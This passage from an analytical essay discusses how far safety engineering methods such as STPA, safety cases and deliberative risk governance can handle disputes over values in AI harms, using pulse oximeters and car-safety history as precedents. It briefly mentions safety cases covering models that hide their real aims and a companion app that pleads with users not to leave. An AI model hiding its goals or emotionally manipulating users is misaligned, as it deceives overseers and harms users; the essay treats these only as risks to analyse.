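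But people can overlook a published judgement for years. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, gives the example of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Most are much less accurate on darker skin, and earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported that nearly 12% of Black patients with an apparently adequate reading had dangerously little oxygen, compared with under 4% of white patients. The US Food and Drug Administration issued an alert the following year.

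Nobody disputed the loss in this case, since everyone agrees that doctors should notice when a patient lacks oxygen. The value judgement was about how much error to tolerate. According to Kroll and colleagues, Black engineers did much of the work of exposing the problem.

Appointing an official critic is a poor substitute for genuine dissent. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team knew the dissent was not genuine. Genuine dissent can also fail, as it did when several engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather and managers under pressure launched it anyway.

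Another worry is that engineering language leaves out what people most want to say, although the list of losses can be written in ordinary words. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of controls and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly, and the Dutch ombudsman staff had made a similar complaint about their map. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* concedes that such methods impose a particular understanding of a system on the world. Kroll and colleagues add that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

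Extending the method also changes what "safe" means. As Kroll and colleagues use the terms, a safety claim is that a system avoids its listed losses in every foreseen state, whereas risk management means deciding how much loss to tolerate. "No aircraft collides" is a safety claim. The invented school trust was managing risk when it decided that up to 20% of stuck pupils could go without help, whatever it called that decision. Most contested losses need a tolerance like this, because preventing them entirely would mean giving up something else people value.

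Internet companies already set such tolerances in advance. Under a practice called site reliability engineering, managers give an online service an "error budget". If they require it to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that uses up its budget has to delay new features. The standard textbook says that this removes the politics from negotiations between the engineers responsible for reliability and those building the product. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics to the moment when leaders set the budget.

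Moving it there can help, because the leaders commit themselves before they know whose launch the budget will delay, and they have to explain any later exception. The trust's governors could do the same. But this depends on leaders having authority over everyone concerned, and public knowledge has no such leaders.

Extending the method is a good response to the complaint that analysts settle political questions out of sight, provided outsiders can read and challenge the list of losses. It does much less to answer the objection that analysts should not settle these questions at all.

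### Narrowing the method to physical and some psychological harm

Other defenders of safety engineering want engineers to address only harms that people largely agree on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a traditional definition under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, seriously damage property or damage the environment. Other harms would then be left to courts, regulators and parliaments, which have procedures for handling disagreement and the authority to settle it.

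This division has advantages. Managers tend to listen when a safety engineer warns that a product could kill someone, and they might listen less if the engineer's list of losses also included unoriginal essays. Few people would want engineers to decide which facts a chatbot must mention before an election. A right to privacy also protects someone even when the analysts' indicator shows that most people do not mind.

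Feakins and colleagues focus mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now include them in their safety frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice. AI safety cases often concentrate on catastrophic risks and the decision to release a model, and may rest on tests that found no dangerous abilities. In aviation, a safety case covers an aircraft from early design to disposal. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

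The two camps disagree more about when a safety case should begin and end than about which harms belong in it. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues covers two dangers that already worry AI developers, help with making weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their real aims, but not eroded skills. Timing still matters for skills, because people would lose them only after a model's release, and a safety case that ended at release could never include that harm. Koopman's definition of a loss, which includes negative societal externalities, would let a safety case cover a much wider range of harms.

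A related dispute is whether making an AI system follow human values is the same as making it safe. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that it is not, and Kroll and colleagues took up the argument in 2026. Value alignment means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match what people want, which to an engineer is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do. Safety concerns the harm the system may cause to others even when it meets its requirements.

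Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. The car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. Similarly, a companion app could give a lonely user the company they ask for and still cause them to lose sleep.

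Separating alignment from safety is useful because developers then cannot present a well-behaved model as proof of a safe product. But safety engineers still cannot avoid arguments about values. If a system's purpose can cause harm, as Khlaaf says, somebody has to question that purpose. The distinction is also less sharp in STPA than in Khlaaf's account, because the STPA handbook counts mission failure as a loss. An AI tutor that leaves pupils less able to work alone has both failed to meet its requirement and caused a loss.

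It is also unclear where a narrow definition should stop. Khlaaf describes safety as typically protecting lives, the natural environment or monetary assets. But the worst consequences Khlaaf lists for one example, a language model with biased output, include manipulation and radicalisation that lead to physical or mental injury. For a companion app, an analyst would have to decide how much distress counts as an injury, which is the kind of judgement the narrow definition was supposed to avoid.

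### How the "second collision" became a loss

In the early 1960s the American car industry defined road safety narrowly, as the "three E's": engineering, education and enforcement. As Kroll and colleagues explain, engineering meant the design of roads, while education and enforcement were ways to improve drivers. The list left out the design of the car, the one thing that the manufacturers controlled. In STPA's terms, they had put their own product outside the system boundary.

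In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader argued that safety analysis should include the car itself. In a typical crash, the car hits something, then its occupants hit the inside of the car. This "second collision" injures them, and designers can reduce the harm by fitting seat belts. Nader also counted harm to pedestrians. Kroll and colleagues write that the industry and its regulators had previously refused to count either kind of harm as a loss.

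The car industry considered road deaths unacceptable but blamed them on bad drivers and bad roads. The history of car safety is therefore better evidence about disputes over responsibility than about disputes over values, and it doesn't show that people will ever agree on what manipulation is. But it does show that safety work can begin before people agree on which losses a designer must prevent.

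Engineering helped produce that agreement. Researchers had studied crash injuries since the 1940s, and Volvo had begun fitting modern three-point seat belts in 1959. Once a belt could have saved a passenger, it became harder to blame the death on the driver alone. Something similar may happen with companion apps, since the app Flourish already doesn't use emotional tactics when users say goodbye.

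Politics and scandal mattered at least as much. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 the company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Later that year Congress unanimously passed a law requiring federal safety standards for new cars.

The courts took longer to accept that manufacturers should design cars for collisions. In 1966 one federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer need not do so, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later another court ruled that collisions are foreseeable and that manufacturers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

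Factories had gone through a similar change half a century earlier. Kroll and colleagues recount how owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers, until safety writers began to argue for machines that could not run without the guard in place. From 1911, American states also passed laws that made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, which gave owners a financial reason to listen.

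People who agreed on the loss still disagreed about the remedy. Many American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974. Hardly anyone had changed their mind about the second collision, but people disagreed about how much inconvenience the government could impose to prevent it.

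Pedestrians had to wait much longer than passengers for protection. The United States still had no standard for protecting them from the front of a car when regulators proposed one in 2024, nearly sixty years after Nader's book. Passengers are often the people who buy cars, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to protect them once safety helped sell cars. People who suffer from a chatbot's effects but never use it are like pedestrians, because its developer has less commercial reason to protect them.

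This history counts against a fixed, narrow definition of loss. If safety engineers in 1965 had worked only on losses that everyone already expected car makers to prevent, they would have left out the second collision. It also counts against the idea that a good enough analysis will win people over, because crash researchers had the evidence for years before the law changed.

### Making hazard analysis part of a public process

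A further reply accepts that engineers cannot settle disputes about values and places their work inside a process that can. The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn argued in 2002 that the way to handle a risk should depend on why it is difficult. In a framework that Renn wrote for the International Risk Governance Council in 2005, each added difficulty brings more people into the discussion. The examples from AI here are additions:

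| Difficulty | Example | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the cause and the remedy are well known | A school leaks pupils' data | The staff responsible |
| Complex: the causes are hard to trace | AI summaries may cost Wikipedia some of its editors | Outside experts as well |
| Uncertain: the evidence cannot settle the matter yet | Doctors may lose skill after years of using AI | The affected groups as well, to discuss how much caution is worth its cost |
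| Ambiguous: people interpret the same evidence differently or hold different values | A companion app pleads with users not to leave | The wider public as well |

The US National Research Council reached a compatible view in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*, which recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. The people affected help decide what the analysts should study, the analysts report back, and the discussion may then raise new questions. The report also recommended starting deliberation when people first formulate the problem, and fitting the amount of effort to the decision. In STPA, this would involve outsiders from the first step, but a team would not need to hold public meetings about routine losses such as leaked passwords.

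Dobbe and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They want stakeholders to be able to object at four points: when developers state whom a system is for, when they choose what information it represents, when they choose what it optimises, and when an organisation puts it to use. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as feedback that designers need to change their specification. They conclude that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not only a means to it. That goes too far, because a hospital could debate carefully which insulin pump to buy and still choose one that kills patients.

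A process of this kind is weak at its first step, where somebody has to classify the dispute. A vendor can describe a companion app's pleas to its users as a complex matter of user psychology, and so consult experts instead of the public. The value judgement is then hidden in the classification rather than in the list of losses.

A loss list with a column for dissent offers a partial safeguard. A team could agree beforehand that any recorded objection to what a loss means or how much it matters sends that entry to the wider discussion, however the vendor describes it. The team would need to filter out frivolous objections, perhaps by requiring each objector to give a reason and name someone who would bear the loss. The list would then determine which disputes reach the people who can settle them.

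Companies may not carry out such a process in good faith. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry which found that consultation mostly served to collect commercially useful concerns, usually began late in development and rarely included people who were affected by the product but did not use it. They also warn of symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts safety procedures without changing what it does. A deliberative process could easily become symbolic too if nobody had to act on its conclusions.

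The process also needs to be run by a body with authority over the product and some accountability to the people affected. The Dutch city has an elected council, and the school trust has governors. The developer of a chatbot sold in a hundred countries has its own board, which answers mainly to investors. National regulators can provide some of that accountability, but they may reach different conclusions about the same model.

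### Which disputes each reply can handle

The three replies are useful for different kinds of dispute.

| Dispute | Extending the method | Narrowing it | Making it part of a public process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Handles it: analysts can plan for the worst case while research continues | Handles it for the harms that remain | Handles it, but slowly, and experts do most of the work |
| What counts as a loss | Partly: both versions can go on the list | Leaves it to legislators and courts | Partly: people may agree on a constraint without agreeing on the concept |
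| How much each loss matters | Records the disagreement only | Handles it where the law has already set a priority | Handles it best, if an accountable body makes the final decision |
| Who counts as a stakeholder | Does not handle it | Partly: legal rights protect people whom nobody invited | Partly: the organiser still sends the invitations |

The consensus objection has little force in disputes about facts. Engineers have long worked with incomplete evidence, and whether doctors lose skill from using AI is an empirical question, like whether a seal fails in the cold.

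Disputes over what counts as a loss are harder, but an extended version of the method can do more to resolve them than its critics allow. People who define manipulation differently still supported the constraint on a companion app's goodbyes. Gallie's argument suggests that such agreement will often be out of reach for concepts such as education, where each side believes it is defending the true version. In those cases it is better to list each side's version as a separate loss, though somebody will have to choose between them later.

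People disagree about that choice because they weigh learning and privacy differently, and the critics are largely right that safety engineering alone cannot settle it. No hazard analysis can establish how much learning is worth a given loss of privacy, and a voting rule cannot do so neutrally either. An accountable body can decide after hearing both sides, as drug regulators do when they weigh side effects against delay, and it can use STPA to identify which losses each design would risk. Narrowing the method avoids the question only where a legislature has already answered it, for example by making a right to privacy prevail over a company's convenience.

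None of the replies deals fully with the dispute over who counts, because the organiser of a public process chooses who takes part, just as the analysts choose whom to include in their analysis. Legal rights are the most dependable protection, because people can rely on them without being included in the process. For harms that the law does not yet cover, people outside the process have to campaign, as Nader did, until the designers can no longer treat them as part of the environment.
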